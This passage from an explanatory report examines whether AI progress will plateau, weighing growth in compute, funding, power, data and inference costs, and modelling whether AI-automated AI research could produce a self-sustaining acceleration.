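People who expect a plateau argue that companies can't keep multiplying their computing power, money and data, and that each multiplication brings a smaller improvement anyway. Some add that the rapid gains since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which may provide only a one-time boost. People who expect gains to continue have an answer to each point. Both sides also draw lessons from late 2024, when many observers thought the plateau had arrived.

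### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and "scaling has hit a wall" became a popular summary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It and xAI's Grok 3 had the largest known pretraining runs at the time. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an overview from an AI safety nonprofit, concluded that neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. Most reports attributed this to a shortage of good text, but Redwood Research thought the evidence was also consistent with low returns from good text. It left open the possibility that the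 larger run had helped more than it seemed, since GPT-4.5 was better than other OpenAI models in many respects and had probably not had very effective reinforcement learning, which is inconvenient with such a large model.

The reports that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI were right. The losses the company published two years later barely changed between GPT-4 and o3. But Anthropic's loss kept falling over the same period, and OpenAI's fell steeply in 2026, so the returns to pretraining had not run out, whatever had held OpenAI back.

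The reports were wrong about ability. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, including o1-mini, two months before the headlines. By Epoch AI's scores, the index rose 10.4 points in the 18 months from GPT-4 to o1-mini and another 10.4 in the seven months from o1-mini to o3.

Optimists conclude that overall progress can continue when one source of it stalls, because researchers move their effort to another. Sceptics can fairly answer that reasoning models were a new method that nobody could have predicted from the pretraining curve, and that the next stall might come without a replacement.

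### How fast the inputs have grown

Most of the following growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026. The two on installed computing power come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier language-model training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Recent years |
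| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| World's installed AI computing power | about 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Since 2023 |

These rates can't all continue. A company's training runs can grow faster than its stock of chips only if each run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer than the one before. Its stock can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the world's chips rises.

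Training runs are close to their practical limit in length. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. If the trend continues, the leading models will reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold.

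The figure of 5 times is also less certain for recent models, because companies seldom disclose their training compute. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. A small final training run doesn't imply a small budget, so a company's total computing power is a better measure of the input.

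### When the money runs short

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

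Keeping up growth of 4 times a year would then require spending on new chips to multiply by about 2.7 each year, if their computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

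Money is already tighter for the large technology companies that build most of the data centres. The combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance more AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Most of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which earns money from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors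 lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but charged 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the arrangement depends on financially strong suppliers, who can't guarantee every larger funding round. It also depends on AI companies' revenue continuing to grow. A few quarters of weak revenue could make lenders more cautious long before chips or power ran out.

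If investment stopped growing, computing power would still increase. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled, so the latest year's purchases make up two thirds of it. If spending then stayed flat, chips improved by 49% a year and none wore out, the stock would grow by 99% in the first year, 74% in the second and 63% in the third. This is why Epoch AI expects no "wall" even if the growth of the top companies' computing power slows sharply around 2029.

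Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow at about the same date, because of limits on investment or chip factories. In May 2025 it guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of factory capacity. If that share grew by about 70% a year, in line with large technology companies' spending, AI would use all the capacity by the end of 2028, and further growth would need new factories. It also expected a lag of perhaps two or three years before slower compute growth slowed AI progress. On these estimates, a plateau caused by a lack of compute would not show on the charts until the early 2030s.

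### Power, factories and waiting times

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Limit | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
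| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because training happens in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the model learns little from the extra text.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as many operations as Llama's, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, simpler arithmetic by 2, and spreading the work over a longer run by 3. It would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or around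 6 gigawatts.

The power supply has since grown faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate was that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and most large AI supercomputers are in the United States. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, so if that trend continues, the largest would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029.

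Waiting times may matter more than any fixed ceiling. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects also take longer to bear fruit:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
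| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next stage, so longer lead times would slow scaling. A single company would have a trillion dollars' worth of chips around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on the old trend.

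The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's lenders also paid for one stage without waiting for returns from the one before. But the longest waits in the table apply to investments several times larger than OpenAI's current yearly spending, so spending hasn't yet reached the level needed to properly test the forecast.

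### Running out of text

Data is the slowest-growing input. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each of its parameters. If a developer keeps that ratio, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute means doubling the text.

| Training run | Operations | Tokens needed at Chinchilla's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4's compute | 2 × 10^25 | 8 trillion |
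| Anthropic's upper limit for most 2026 models | 10^26 | 18 trillion |
| Grok 4's compute | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion |

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and projected that this would grow by half by 2030, or about 7% a year. Demand that doubles every year would soon overtake this supply. Much of the web is also useless for training, so the shortage should begin well before models have trained on all of it. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that the supply of text plausibly falls somewhat short even at 2026 levels of compute and much further short at 2028–2030 levels.

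According to the same discussion, a shortage of data wouldn't disprove the scaling laws. They would still correctly predict the loss for a given amount of data, but developers could no longer use them to get a better model. People who say "scaling has failed" may mean that the laws no longer hold, or that they hold but nobody has the resources to scale further.

Developers can stretch the supply of training data by training on the same text several times or by adding images, audio and video, which Epoch AI thought might triple the usable data. They can also select text more carefully, which in Patel and Han's small experiments saved more compute than better model designs did. Epoch AI estimated that, with such measures, between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030. That range is very wide, but even the low end would support a training run of 6 × 10^28 operations,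 over 100 times as many as Grok 4's.

Anthropic set records in 2026 without the giant training runs for which a shortage of text would matter most, which suggests that the shortage is not yet decisive. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a run below 10^26 operations needs at most 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the web. However, many developers use more text per parameter than Chinchilla did, and good text is much scarcer than text in general.

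Models can also generate training text, called synthetic data. This text can rephrase or combine what a model has already learned, but a model trained on its own unchecked output may also learn its own mistakes. Synthetic data works best when an external check, such as running a program or verifying a proof, can reject bad output.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check. The model produces its own training material by attempting tasks that can be scored, which developers call environments, so the scarce input is good environments instead of text. In May 2025 Redwood Research believed that a lack of useful environments was limiting reinforcement learning, though companies were adding them quickly. It didn't know how many were being built by hand. This matters because skilled labour is hard to multiply by ten every year, while the supply of environments generated by programs or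 AI models can grow with computing power.

In November 2026, METR found rapid gains on work that a program can check but poor results on open-ended tasks. This contrast fits the view that the data limit has moved but not disappeared. Data could run short in some fields while remaining plentiful in programming and mathematics.

### What each step costs

Sceptics also argue that increases in inputs bring smaller and smaller gains. Under the 2022 Chinchilla formula, each further reduction in loss of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. The following table shows how long each of three successive reductions of 0.05 would take at different rates of compute growth, starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.227.

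| Reducible loss | Extra compute | Compute doubles yearly | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute and efficiency together grow 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.227 to 0.177 | 5 times | 2.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 0.177 to 0.127 | 9 times | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.127 to 0.077 | 26 times | 4.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

Optimists first point to the last two columns. The third step needs 26 times as much compute, which growth of fivefold a year would supply in about two years. Better methods would shorten the wait. Redwood Research cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen about threefold a year. With both trends, the third step takes just over a year.

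But each step takes longer than the last in every column of the table, so the sceptics are right that loss falls more and more slowly at constant growth rates. Limits on money and chips matter so much because if compute only doubled every year and methods stopped improving, the third step would take almost five years. Better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to them.

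The optimists' second answer is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, which is what people pay for. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairly clean comparison, because neither was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was only 3% lower, yet it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI may also have improved other parts of GPT-4.5's training, so the lower loss may not explain the whole gain.

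The main uncertainty is whether equal falls in loss will keep bringing equal or larger gains in ability. If they do, ability can keep rising steadily even while loss falls slowly. If each fall brings a smaller gain, the two kinds of diminishing returns compound, and ability plateaus sooner.

Ability can also rise with almost no change in loss, as it did at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3. Redwood Research guessed that, including such gains, better methods had recently had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.5 each year. With compute itself growing 3.5 times a year, the combined effect would be growth of about 16 times a year. The 4.5 figure was estimated by eye and depends heavily on the choice of tests, because mathematics and competition programming improved much more than other fields.

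### A lift that works only once?

Between 2024 and 2026, much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. One reason to think this was a one-off gain is that reinforcement learning started with so little compute. A company might have used 1 unit on it for every 100 units on pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
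| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

A company that uses about 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share a hundredfold while only doubling its total compute. The next tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much total compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the company's computing power, and progress should slow towards its old pace. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, and Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that companies could use about 30 times more than o3 did.

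That room should mostly have gone by late 2026 if companies had kept scaling up tenfold with each generation, but the trend hasn't slowed. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. They reached about 40, 14 months ahead of the old trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed many of its tasks in between. It also doesn't rule out that the gains from reinforcement learning ended and better pretraining took over, as the fall in OpenAI's loss suggests.

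Toby Ord's version of the argument concerns the cost of using a model. In October 2025, he wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that pretraining had stalled and that companies were now paying for progress every time a model answered a question. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but the cost of inference, the computing a model does to answer, grows with every use.

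Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably based on. For each of three tests, Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. This gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement came from writing longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

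| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Scores rose by about the same number of points each time the length of the answers doubled, so steady gains would need exponentially longer answers. Ord analyzed one pair of models and had to guess that the older one was the base. The sources of the gains are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long answers.

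### Dearer answers or bigger tasks?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes this conclusion. It argues that costs can rise because a model spends more on the same task or because it takes on a larger one, and that only the first brings AI closer to costing as much as a person.

| Work | Cost for a person | Cost for the AI | AI's share of human cost |
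|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, one-hour task | $100 | $3 | 3% |
| Newer model, ten-hour task | $1,000 | $30 | 3% |
| Older model thinking 20 times as long, one-hour task | $100 | $60 | 60% |

The newer model's work costs ten times as much but is also worth ten times as much, and the same gain could be repeated many times. By contrast, having a model think 20 times as long on the same task uses up most of the gap between its cost and a human's. Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind. It said that some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

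METR's public data support this, although the costs must be estimated from token counts and list prices. When leading models succeeded at tasks near their 50% horizon, they cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that share didn't rise from one model to the next. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. These figures favour the models somewhat, because models tend to succeed at tasks that are cheap for them.

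Ord has found signs in METR's charts that the cost per hour of work is rising. He divides the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon by the length of the horizon. That budget must also cover tasks much longer than the horizon, so the method overstates the hourly cost. On the current evidence, Redwood Research has the better case about 2025, at least for programming tasks. Ord's three tests instead show that a model can score higher on a fixed set of questions by thinking for longer.

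Total demand for inference could still limit training. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products, a larger share than in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research, though revenue from those customers helps pay for more chips.

### The falling price of a given score

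Inference costs look less permanent given how fast prices are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

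If prices fall 13-fold a year, an ability that requires answers 30 times as expensive would return to the old price in about 16 months. Chips explain only a small part of the decline, since their performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of almost 9 comes from better models, more efficient software and competition.

The rate varies with the test and the time since a model first reached a given score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Other studies give different rates. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found declines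 of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. A subsidy could affect the level of prices, but it can hardly explain the trend. If the true cost were three times the price, correcting for it would delay the curve by about five months. A subsidy could produce a 13-fold fall every year only if it also multiplied every year.

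Another commenter, Mira, argued that the price of finished work falls more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score, because users also pay for failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. That seems likely for work that only a person can check. If reviewing each result takes $20 of an employee's time, cutting the AI cost from $5 to $0.40 lowers the total cost by less than a fifth.

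Falling prices also don't show that the best models will keep improving. Roodman and Bye measured the price of scores that some model had already reached. If the highest scores stopped rising, competition and better software could keep cutting the price of reaching them for years.

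## Could AI that does AI research turn the trend into a takeoff?

Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips at recent rates, but they may soon have another way to speed up progress. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company can run thousands of them on chips it already owns. If those systems find ways to get more out of the chips, the company can run even more systems. People who expect a takeoff mostly expect this loop to drive it. Many sceptics accept that the loop exists but doubt that each cycle will be shorter than the last.

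### How the loop works

Suppose AI can do all of a company's research, and the company stops buying chips.

1. The company runs 10,000 copies of its best model as researchers.
2. They find a way to run the same model with half the computing power.
3. The company can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or use the saving to train and run a more capable model.
4. The larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement.

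In the next round there are twice as many researchers, but the easiest improvements are gone. If the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, efficiency doubles sooner than it did last time. Otherwise each doubling takes longer, and the feedback loop weakens even though AI is doing all the research.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, METR, July 2026) reports that some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to its further improvement, while others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement means AI that builds its own successor. Whitfill and Cunningham ask instead whether there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI's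 contribution keeps speeding up progress even if nobody adds people, chips or data.

Full automation doesn't guarantee such an acceleration, because each improvement could make the next one much harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

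### The standard model

Economists describe the loop with a formula adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency: how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power |
| R | Research effort |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra effort speeds up research |
| β (beta) | How quickly improvements get harder to find as S rises |
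| c | A constant that sets the overall pace |

λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.6, ten times the effort makes research only about four times as fast.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so it increases over time only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

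| With λ = 0.6 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Each doubling of S takes | 7% less time than the last | The same time | 32% longer than the last |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 47 |
| Time for endless doublings | 15 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in under four years. The formula gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years, though physical limits would stop the growth before then. If r is 0.6, the same thousandfold gain takes more than 23 years. The two cases look much alike at first. When r is 1.2, the second doubling comes only about 12 days sooner than it would at a constant pace.

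A fading loop can also begin with a burst. If r is 0.6 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, software efficiency at first grows four times as fast as before. The pace then declines, returning to its old level once efficiency has doubled five times, a 32-fold rise. Those five doublings take less time than three did before automation. An observer who saw only the first doubling could easily mistake the burst for the start of an explosion.

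### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times effort doubles per year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper behind METR's note, assumes that both have tripled every year. That makes r equal to 1, the boundary between acceleration and fading.

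Their figure for effort covers both people and the computing power used in research. It rests on estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of software progress differ much more. If effort tripled every year, the estimates that the paper collects imply these values of r:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
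|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of frontier-sized models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Pretraining and later training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Pretraining and later training, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

These values support either a takeoff or a feedback loop that fades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made r central to the debate in 2025. In a later Forethought model, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

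All these estimates come from years when people did most of the research and their computing power kept growing. It is unclear whether r would stay the same if millions of AI researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, either software progress will speed up too or r will turn out to be lower.

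### How much research does AI already do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its research. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI. None of the work reached the top grade, full autonomy, but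 Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Anthropic's own models did the grading, so the exact share may be inaccurate, but grading errors alone probably don't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose AI did part of the work instantly and for free, and people spread their time over the rest.

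| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last research tasks. A modest effect today is therefore compatible with a very large one later, provided that AI can do those tasks, which may be the hardest.

More direct evidence on productivity varies widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

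Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate is far below eight because the additional code can be less useful.

AI may be improving at research judgement too. Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

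In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information, not evidence that the loop of AI improving AI can already sustain itself.

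### Is the loop strong enough yet?

While people still do part of the research, doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two links to the model:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1

They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, or grow by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

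The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over that period, the gain would be only about 9% per point. On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as a takeoff would require.

The result depends heavily on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. At the 2.5-fold estimate, the required gain rises to 18%.

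An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.25 times as productive and the next eight made them another 3.2 times as productive. The total is still fourfold and the average still 9%, but the recent gain is almost 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Whitfill and Cunningham call this link, from better models to faster research, the most uncertain in the loop.

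### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. Using the same economic model, Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. With the paper's other values unchanged, his range would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points. A multiplier that low is possible, because programmers may greatly overstate their own gains and faster coding speeds up only part of the research.

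*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the rest of the case against a takeoff. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, while further progress needs exponentially more money and chips. Writing in September, Naam saw no sign that overall progress was accelerating. He also thinks the AI 2027 scenario, like time horizons, overstates how well AI handles real research.

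Diminishing returns are weaker evidence against a takeoff than they appear. Improvements get harder to find whenever β is above zero, which is true in both the accelerating case and the fading case above. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, found that progress had sped up but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. An accelerating loop could produce that pattern too. Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether AI can add research effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

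A better argument is that companies have been adding people, chips and AI assistance while the ECI has stayed close to a straight line. If AI assistance were already powerful, the line would probably bend upward, unless ideas were getting harder to find just as fast. Naam suggests that better AI may be needed even to keep up the present pace.

Evidence from inside Anthropic has since weakened the claim that nothing is accelerating, although most of what METR found most informative remains secret. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speed-up. That would make AI's own contribution about 1.8-fold, which requires 1.8 to 2.7 times the research effort, depending on whether λ is 1 or 0.6. That increase in effort is above the range implied by Naam's estimate, but spread over 16 ECI points it is 4–6% per point, which wouldn't make the loop self-sustaining.

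Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is at the pessimistic end of what the data allow, but most of the published figures are consistent with a loop that is somewhat too weak to sustain itself in 2026.

### Will research go the way of mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the strength of today's feedback loop is a poor guide to what will happen once AI matches the best human researchers. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI improves quickly wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers. Much of AI research seems to fit, since a researcher can change a training method and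 measure whether the loss falls.

Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Current systems already work at about ten times human speed, so progress could then speed up considerably even if the AI's ideas were no better than a person's.

The comparison has limits. A proof checker can verify a proof with little computation, whereas a new training method may need an expensive test on a large model. Research also requires open-ended judgment, and models still did poorly at that in METR's November update. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel himself agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

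*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes another reason early gains could fade. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to pick the apples it can't reach. The owner gets one large harvest, and the next large gain requires a taller robot. A company might likewise see its agents make hundreds of improvements in a month and then very few.

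Gains can also stall if AI speeds up only part of a process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Making that step free would cut the total by only 50%, so further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of models.

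### Scarce computing power

The main objection to a software-only takeoff is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other development work. With the same chips, a hundred times as many researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

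How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists often use this formula, here with equal weights for labour and computing power:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ (rho) is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. The table shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour but the number of chips stays the same. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute.

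| Research labour | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With ρ at −0.5, no number of AI researchers can raise research effort more than fourfold. There would be a burst of progress, and then the loop would need more chips. With ρ at 0.5, a shortage of chips would hardly slow the loop.

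Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to reality by looking at how the mix of staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with relative prices from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power could easily replace each other. In a second model, where experiments grow along with the largest AI models, the two were strong complements, and extra labour was of little use without extra chips. The data cover only four companies and can't show which of the two models is right.

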